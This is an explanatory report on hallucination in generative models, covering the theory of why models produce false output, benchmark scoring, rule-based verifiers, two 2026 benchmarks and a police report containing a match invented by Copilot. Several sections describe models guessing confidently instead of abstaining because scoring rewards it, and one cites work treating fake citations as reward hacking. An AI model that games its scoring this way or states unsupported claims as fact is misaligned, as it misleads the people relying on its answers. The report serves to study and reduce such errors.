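# Hallucination in generative models used for high-stakes decisions, and rule-based verification as a remedy

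## What hallucination is and why generative models do it

Generative models are programs that learn from large collections of examples and then produce new material of the same kind, such as text, speech transcripts, images, plans, or the next few seconds of a car's steering. The best known are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. All generative models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce plausible output that is false or that their source does not support.

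Many hallucinations do little harm. They matter most in high-stakes decisions, those in which a wrong input can harm someone's health or deprive them of liberty, money or legal rights. Developers can try to make the model err less, or they can put a separate check between the model and whoever relies on it. How much they can achieve through better training alone depends on why models hallucinate, and researchers disagree about the cause.

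### Two failures under one name

A *factual* hallucination is a false claim about the world. A *faithfulness* hallucination contradicts a source the user supplied or adds something that isn't in it. If a summary of a patient's notes adds a penicillin allergy that the notes never mention, the summary is unfaithful even if the patient has the allergy. If the notes wrongly list an allergy and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but false. Checking the summary against the notes will therefore catch different errors from checking it against the facts about the patient.

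Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of factual hallucination in text in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Speech transcription provides an example of a faithfulness hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy* recounts a 2024 finding by Koenecke and colleagues that OpenAI's transcription model Whisper had put fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. In image description, a typical hallucination is the mention of a dog that is not in the photograph. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes classifiers for flagging such passages, though a simple two-way version still mislabelled about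 one sentence in five.

The definition of hallucination is less settled than these examples suggest. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, and as an ordinary error if the model expresses doubt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone who uses the term should state what counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. That seems right, because a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until the reader knows whether the answers were checked against an encyclopedia or a document the model was given.

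"Hallucination" is the established term, but some writers prefer *confabulation*, the clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive. Confabulation is arguably the better word, since a language model isn't seeing things that aren't there.

### Why true training text still yields false output

A language model works by next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it, and repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on a large body of text until its probabilities match, as closely as possible, how people actually continue sentences. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders score well. No step in this basic loop looks up facts. *A practical risk framework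 for large language model use* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations, and that a fluent, confident one can still be wrong.

Models pick up falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-trained base model would still generate some falsehoods even if that text contained none. Their argument compares producing valid text with telling valid text from invalid.

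Split all the plausible texts under consideration into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. Now set up a yes-or-no test. Half its items come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier for this test: take the probability that it assigns to a text, call the text valid if the probability is above 1/|*E*|, and call it an error otherwise. The theorem ties the model's error rate as a generator to its error rate as a classifier:

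$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' actual share of the training distribution.

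If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The same error has a weight of only 1/(2|*E*|) in the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate. If the classifier instead rejects valid texts that make up, say, 30% of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model must also place about 30% of its output below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can account for very little of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors.

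The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix in the test. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* wrongly attributes it to mistakes that accumulate from word to word. The proof does not involve individual words, so the result would also hold for a model that produced whole documents at once.

This argument depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that if it were not, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its score in pretraining, so a capable enough model should end up with a small δ. Consistent with this, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though it lost some of that calibration in later training.

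### Facts that appear only once

For spelling and grammar, the lower bound on errors is close to zero, because consistent patterns let a model tell correct text from incorrect text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to image recognition: a program can learn to sort photos of cats from photos of dogs, but not to label each photo with the pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

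Alan Turing devised an estimate that helps predict how many errors to expect on such facts. The share of a sample that consists of things seen exactly once approximates the share of the population that the sample missed. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings should be of species not yet in the notebook. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A guess at one of these birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

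In full, with *sr* for the share of training examples that are one-offs, *N* for the number of training examples and |*E*| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the bound holds with probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

For dates, the 2/364 term subtracts about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the next term subtracts another half point, leaving a floor of about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, that term is nearly 12 points and the floor drops to about 8% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate comes close to *sr*, so the floor is not far below an achievable error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

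Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the question contained all the information it needed. The likely cause is that the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. Rarity also does not seem to explain why models so often invent references. Most published works appear many times on the web, so few of them should be facts the model saw only once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is simply a poor way to store a catalogue. If so, a list of real publications would help prevent invented references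 in a way that more training data would not.

### Why later training leaves the fault in place

People rarely use base models; they use assistants that have gone through post-training. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the matter to a person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the theorem, Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce hallucination to zero.

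Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores zero, while a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may well score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Because developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models, they select for confident guessing.

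Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, despite its many more wrong answers. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's earlier deficit came from its abstentions.

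Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. Someone who wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right should therefore dock nine points per error.

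Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test-taker should be told the penalty and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt it, since a separate hallucination test can always be outweighed by a hundred accuracy tests. They tried the idea on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard: generate two answers and abstain if they disagree. With ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61% accuracy. With a stated penalty of 1, the same safeguard raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also improved. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

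### Objections to the scoring remedy

A stated penalty works only if the model acts on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models do, mainly on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should increase abstention, instead lowered it by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

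Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it. They still barely responded to the threshold. On a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, they averaged 0.037. A rise in abstention may therefore reflect only the wording of the prompt. The four large models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the stakes rose, so small models are probably the worst case, but the large models were also badly overconfident at the higher penalties.

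The Live Science essay, republished from The Conversation, objects on commercial grounds. It argues that users would leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of queries, and that estimating confidence for every answer would take a great deal of computing. The 30% figure seems too high, since it applies an example about rare facts to everything people ask. The concern about incentives is harder to dismiss for consumer products. The essay reaches the opposite conclusion for medical diagnosis and financial trading, where an error costs more than the extra computing.

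*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them by experiment. The analysis therefore does not show how much hallucination would remain if every benchmark changed its scoring. Human ratings add another pressure in post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement at the expense of truth.

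Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. One way around this is to keep penalizing wrong answers without telling the model the threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for products that use retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it can base its answer on them. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, equivalent to a threshold of 80%, and gives the products only the question, so it measures how they behave as sold. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search can return nothing useful and a guess still beats a blank under right-or-wrong scoring.

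### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues instead that no training or scoring could eliminate hallucination. It treats a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another computable function that gives each question exactly one correct answer. Under this definition, the model hallucinates if it gets some question wrong however long it trains.

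The proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists the models one per row, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate row, and all possible questions one per column. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many. This holds regardless of size, training data or prompting, and a model cannot eliminate its errors by checking its own work.

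The proof is sound, and it rules out a universal problem-solver that learns from examples and is never wrong. It gives no error rate for birthdays or drug doses, because Xu and colleagues construct its "truth" specifically to contradict the models on the list. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply, that a model may hallucinate on infinitely many inputs that together have a negligible chance of coming up.

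The other reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates: it answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem allows for such a system because it is badly calibrated and its δ is large. They therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Xu and colleagues define each question in their formal world as having one correct output, which "I don't know" normally doesn't match, whereas Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues grant that a model may decline any number of questions and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

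Abstaining reduces the range of questions a model answers. A database with a calculator, for example, can't help a lawyer with a new question. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds a more general form of this trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

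In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer has no mechanism for withholding an answer. It must always produce a next token, its confidence reflects how common a pattern is in text rather than whether a claim is true, and it invents content where training data is sparse. In their view, better incentives can change the model's surface behavior without removing the cause.

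The claim about withholding is too strong, since GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov would answer that "I don't know" is just another learned string of words. Perhaps it is, but it still prevents false answers when a model produces it in the right places. There is evidence that models have some usable signal about when to decline. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between tries, is another way to extract such a signal. But the signal is imperfect, as the overconfidence at high penalties showed.

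The two camps are closer on the remedy than their papers' titles suggest. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim does not match. They report that it let no false answers through in their tests, though it can verify only what its store contains. Xu and colleagues note that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a database or a logic program, because such a model does not learn about the truth only from training examples. They conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control.

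### Verifiers and the arithmetic of checking

In this report, the *generator* is the model that produces the answer, document, plan or action, and the *verifier* is a separate component that approves, rejects or flags that output. A *rule-based verifier* applies explicit rules by a fixed procedure, such as looking up a citation in a database, matching a pattern or running a logic solver. A *model judge* is a language model used as a verifier. A *hybrid system* combines a generator with a rule-based verifier, and engineers call it *neurosymbolic* when the rules are in formal logic. Neurosymbolic systems usually need *formalization*, the translation of a statement or rule from ordinary language into logic that a computer can check. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, can then do the checking.

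Verification is worthwhile because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. If a bookkeeper needs to find which of sixty invoices add up to a given payment, finding the right combination may take an enormous search, but adding up a proposed combination takes a minute. Xu and colleagues list this problem, known as subset sum, among those on which language models are prone to hallucinate. A verifier may also have information that the generator lacks. The classifier in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues uses only the model's own probabilities, so it fails on birthdays missing from the training data, just as the generator does. A clerk could check those birthdays correctly against the birth register. However, checking is not always easier. For example, someone has to read the whole original to judge whether a summary has left out anything important.

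Language models can grade answers more accurately than rules do. Moon compared graders against labels from a blind review of 240 randomly chosen replies. A language model's grades matched the labels on 97.1% of the replies. A fixed procedure, which checked answers against a list of accepted names and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, matched them on 83.8%. However, Kalai and colleagues note that model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

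How much a verifier helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the generator's outputs that are wrong. Let *m* be the chance of a *false approval*, meaning that the verifier accepts an output that is wrong. Let *r* be the verifier's *recall*, the share of correct outputs that it accepts. (Studies of error detectors often use "recall" for the share of errors caught, which is 1 − *m* here.) Among the outputs that get through, the wrong share is

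$$\frac{em}{em + (1-e)\,r}$$

Take a generator that is wrong 10% of the time and a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 900 are right, and the result depends heavily on recall:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Recall 90% | Recall 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved | 810 | 135 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs rejected | 188 | 863 |
| Wrong share of approved outputs | 0.25% | 1.5% |

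Checking divides the odds of error among approved outputs by the ratio of *r*, the share of correct outputs the verifier approves (its recall), to *m*, the share of wrong outputs it approves. With the same *m*, the odds are divided by 45 at a recall of 90% but by only 7.5 at a recall of 15%. The verifier with 15% recall therefore leaves 863 outputs for a person to deal with, and the few it approves are six times as likely to be wrong. If *m* equals *r*, approval gives no information about whether an output is correct.

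The formula also assumes that a rejected output goes to a person. Some systems instead have the generator try again until an output passes. For a question the generator always gets wrong, a verifier with *m* = 2% will let a wrong answer through after about fifty independent tries on average, and every answer it approves for that question will be wrong.

The verifier's miss rate, *m*, is the number most likely to mislead. Developers often test a verifier on errors they planted themselves, for instance by swapping a date or deleting a "not". A generator's own errors are different, because the generator has learned to produce plausible text. A model judge may even have learned the same falsehoods as the generator, and so approve them. If a verifier misses 2% of planted errors but 20% of real ones, the wrong share of approved outputs in the example rises from 0.25% to 2.4%. Developers therefore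 need to measure *m* on the generator's own errors, using the kind of question it will face in use. Moon found that a confidence cut-off, applied outside the model to decide which answers to release, transferred poorly between sets of trivia questions. Tuned on one set and moved to another, at a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than simply telling the model that it could reply "I abstain".

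## How often current models hallucinate: two benchmarks

Calculating the effect of checking requires *e*, the share of a generator's outputs that are wrong. In tests published during 2026, this share ranged from a few percent to about 30% for the leading models, depending on what the testers asked, whether the model could decline to answer, and what counted as an error. The low figure comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests short facts recalled from memory, and the high one from HalluHard, which tests long answers with citations.

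### Short facts from memory

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The questions are meant to test facts that only an expert would know. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones.

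In one question, the model under test is asked for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. It has no search tool and is told that declining is better than a wrong answer. The correct answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out. With *i* for incorrect answers, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for abstentions, it is

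$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. A rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of the model's answers are false. Out of 1,000 questions, a model with 57% accuracy and an 86% rate fails to answer 430 correctly and gives wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 370. A model with 55% accuracy and a 4.4% rate fails to answer 450 correctly but gives only about 20 wrong answers.

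| Per 1,000 questions | 57% accuracy, 86% rate | 55% accuracy, 4.4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 570 | 550 |
| Wrong | 370 | 20 |
| Partly correct or declined | 60 | 430 |
| Net score | 20 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis ranks models by the net score in the last row, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The first model has higher accuracy, but excluding partly correct answers, about 39% of the answers it gives are false, compared with 3.5% for the second.

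A model can also get a low rate by knowing little and declining nearly every question, so the rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis, 1%. The net score has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

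### How far the rates have fallen

When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the rate as 26% in one place and 28% in another; the paper gives 26%. The next-best models had rates of 48%. Haiku's rate was low partly because it declined to answer many questions; it answered only 16% correctly. The most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, both answered 39% correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively.

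By the spring of 2026, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 17%, for Grok 4.20. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Its sibling, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54.

The 26% and 4% rates are not strictly comparable, because the questions changed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores directly across versions. Most models' net scores fell on the new set, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement. Memorization is also unlikely to explain it, because net scores on the published and unpublished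 questions of version 1.1 differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

Carbon is better evidence of progress than Argon. Its net score and hallucination rate together imply an accuracy of about 59%, so it answers more questions correctly and guesses less than the most accurate models of a year earlier. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Some of its low hallucination rate may come from declining to answer.

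Other leading models still often guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the November board, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in mid-2026, the news site The Decoder reported that it scored 7 points higher overall on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

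Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones, and Carbon gives about 590 and 45. If a correct answer earns one point, Fable scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. With the nine-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a 90% confidence threshold, Carbon scores about +185 and Fable about −1,300. Artificial Analysis has taken a modest step toward such scoring by including the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index, at half the weight of accuracy.

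### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is closer to the way a professional might use a chatbot. The benchmark has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness can testify that a mechanic on trial for assault had said the night before that he was leaving for a city 1,000 miles away.

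After each of the model's first two replies, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims, which gives the model judge something definite to check. The judge splits each reply into single claims, searches the web for up to five rounds per claim, and opens the full text of sources, including PDFs. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

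In one example, a model described SimpleQA, the short-question test from the previous section, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, so a database look-up would have approved it, but under the cited paper's criteria, the answers to questions must not change over time. For coding, where citations are rare, the judge reads the whole reply and flags it if it contains at least one invented package, import or function, so the coding figures count replies, while the other figures count claims.

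Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate over the four domains, 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. Search lowered the rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its "thinking" mode, from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, so the 30% figure applies to the start of 2026 and is probably too high for the best models at the end of that year.

Larger and newer models hallucinated less. The average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano (the smallest OpenAI model tested), 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Reasoning before answering also helped, but more reasoning did not always help more. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more write longer, more detailed replies, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

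### Missing sources and unsupportive ones

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of citation failure separately. A claim can fail in both ways, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.

| Share of claims, research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support claim | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
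| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Search nearly eliminates invented sources, but it does much less to stop models from citing real sources that don't support the claims attributed to them. A simple rule-based verifier can therefore catch a smaller share of hallucinations when models use search. A look-up that caught every missing or misdescribed source would catch 37% of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims and 46% of Opus 4.5's when the models work without search, but only 12% and 24% when they work with it. A checker would have to read the sources to find the rest.

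Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the unsupported claims. Paper titles appear widely online, while the details are often only in the full text, and the models could not open PDFs from the links that search returned. Claude also relied more on encyclopedic pages and GPT more on research papers, which probably accounts for much of the gap between them. Opus 4.5's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose easier sources.

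### When search helps

The benefit of search varied a lot by subject. For Opus 4.5, search cut the hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases, and the coding rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the coding rate fell from 32.2% to 15.8% with search, while the legal rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

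Search works best when the answer is a single fact on a page that is easy to find. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. On harder material, errors often come from failing to find the right page. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave six models search tools, asked them questions about the news, and found that the models were weakest at locating the relevant reports.

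Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which supplying the right documents helped models a great deal. Researchers built a database of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, and gave models the most relevant summaries along with each claim. The best setup scored 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them on macro F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights every type of verdict equally.

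The researchers concluded that the models are limited mainly by access to information, not by reasoning about it. This slightly overstates the result, because a fact-checker's summary comes close to stating the verdict, which makes the experiment an easy test of reading. HalluHard's unsupported claims are a harder case, because the model had often found a real source and still attributed to it something it didn't contain. The unopened PDFs make it difficult to tell how many of those errors came from lack of access and how many from misreading.

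### Why the two pictures differ

Part of the gap between 4% and 30% comes from different denominators. AA-Omniscience divides by the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined, while HalluHard divides by the claims the model made. A fairer comparison divides AA-Omniscience's wrong answers by the total of correct and wrong answers. This gives an error rate of about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1, the latter not far from HalluHard's figure.

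The two benchmarks also define hallucination differently. AA-Omniscience measures only factual hallucination. HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. That standard is reasonable for a court filing or a medical guideline summary, because the reader relies on the citation to check the claim.

Long answers also seem to discourage abstention. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues saw models decline much more often than in the main benchmark. The models were fairly good at declining questions about nonexistent paintings and papers, but worse with real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think that an obscure item leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Conversations add another problem, because a model's earlier mistakes remain in its input. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the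 incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

The HalluHard figure is the more relevant of the two for professional work, but because it is a rate per claim, it understates how many replies contain an error. The research replies that Fan and colleagues used to check their judge contained about twelve claims each. If 30% of claims fail and the failures are independent, only about one such reply in seventy has no failed claims. In practice errors cluster, so the share of replies without any will be higher, but a long answer of this kind probably still contains at least one unsupported claim.

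### How far to trust the judges

Both benchmarks use models as graders. AA-Omniscience's grader has the easier task because it only compares a short answer with a reference answer. Moon's model grader did well on this sort of task. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the original grader because it matched human grading better than the three other models they tried. The current grader is GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

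HalluHard's judge reads a technical source and determines what it supports. To test it, two postgraduates spent about ten hours labeling just over 120 claims from ten research replies. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 97.0% of the claims for whether the source was correct, and on 87.9% for whether the source supported the claim. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims about support. SAFE, an older automatic method that uses only search-result snippets, matched the human labels on 81.8%.

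So the judge is nearly as consistent as a second person would be. But with so few claims, the 87.9% agreement has a margin of error of about six points, and the sample included no legal or medical claims. If most of the disagreements ran in one direction, a measured rate of 30% could be off by as much as 12 points. This possible error makes rankings of models a few points apart unreliable, but it wouldn't undo the finding that search halved Opus 4.5's rate.

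### The same question on different days

A third test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), examined the versions of chatbots that the public uses. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and asylum support.

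Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. The errors were more ordinary and probably harder for a user to notice. Chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several stated a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. In a few cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and one stopped answering coherently.

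Twenty-two questions are too few to yield an error rate, but repeating them daily showed that individual answers can change from one run to the next, which the two larger benchmarks are not built to measure. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score hardly moved, so they score each model on a single run. But an average over thousands of questions can stay steady even when individual answers change. An organization that tests a chatbot once on its own questions and finds no mistakes therefore has only weak evidence about the answers its customers will get later.

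## An invented football match in a police report

Many organizations that use chatbots rely on their staff to catch errors. In the autumn of 2025, a false statement from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot got past a council advisory group and several senior officers at West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England. The statement was about a football match that never took place, and checking an old fixture list would have revealed the mistake.

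The force was preparing for a Europa League match on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel. Birmingham City Council issues the safety certificate for such events and takes advice from a safety advisory group that includes the police, councillors and other bodies. On 16 October, following a police recommendation, the group advised Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. English authorities very rarely bar all of a visiting club's fans, and the Prime Minister publicly called the decision wrong.

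### How the match got into the report

On 24 October the police gave the group a written report on the risks, which listed Maccabi's last match in the UK as one against the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December that the two clubs had never met. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he said West Ham had beaten Olympiacos of Greece 1–0 on the date given in the report. Maccabi's last match in the UK had been at Chelsea, and Mann had been there.

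Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, gave MPs three explanations in six weeks. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" and rejected an MP's suggestion that the force had used an AI search. On 6 January, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said "We do not use AI" and told MPs that an officer had googled the match after finding nothing in the national football policing system. Six days later he wrote to the committee to admit that the match had come from Copilot.

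A further letter, Guildford (2026), traces the path of the invented match. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager asked Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the UK. He or she emailed the result the same day to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics and put it in the tactical plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it at a meeting led by the gold commander, who set the overall strategy. Five weeks later, it went into the report for the advisory group. Another officer had run a Google search, which may explain some of the confusion in January.

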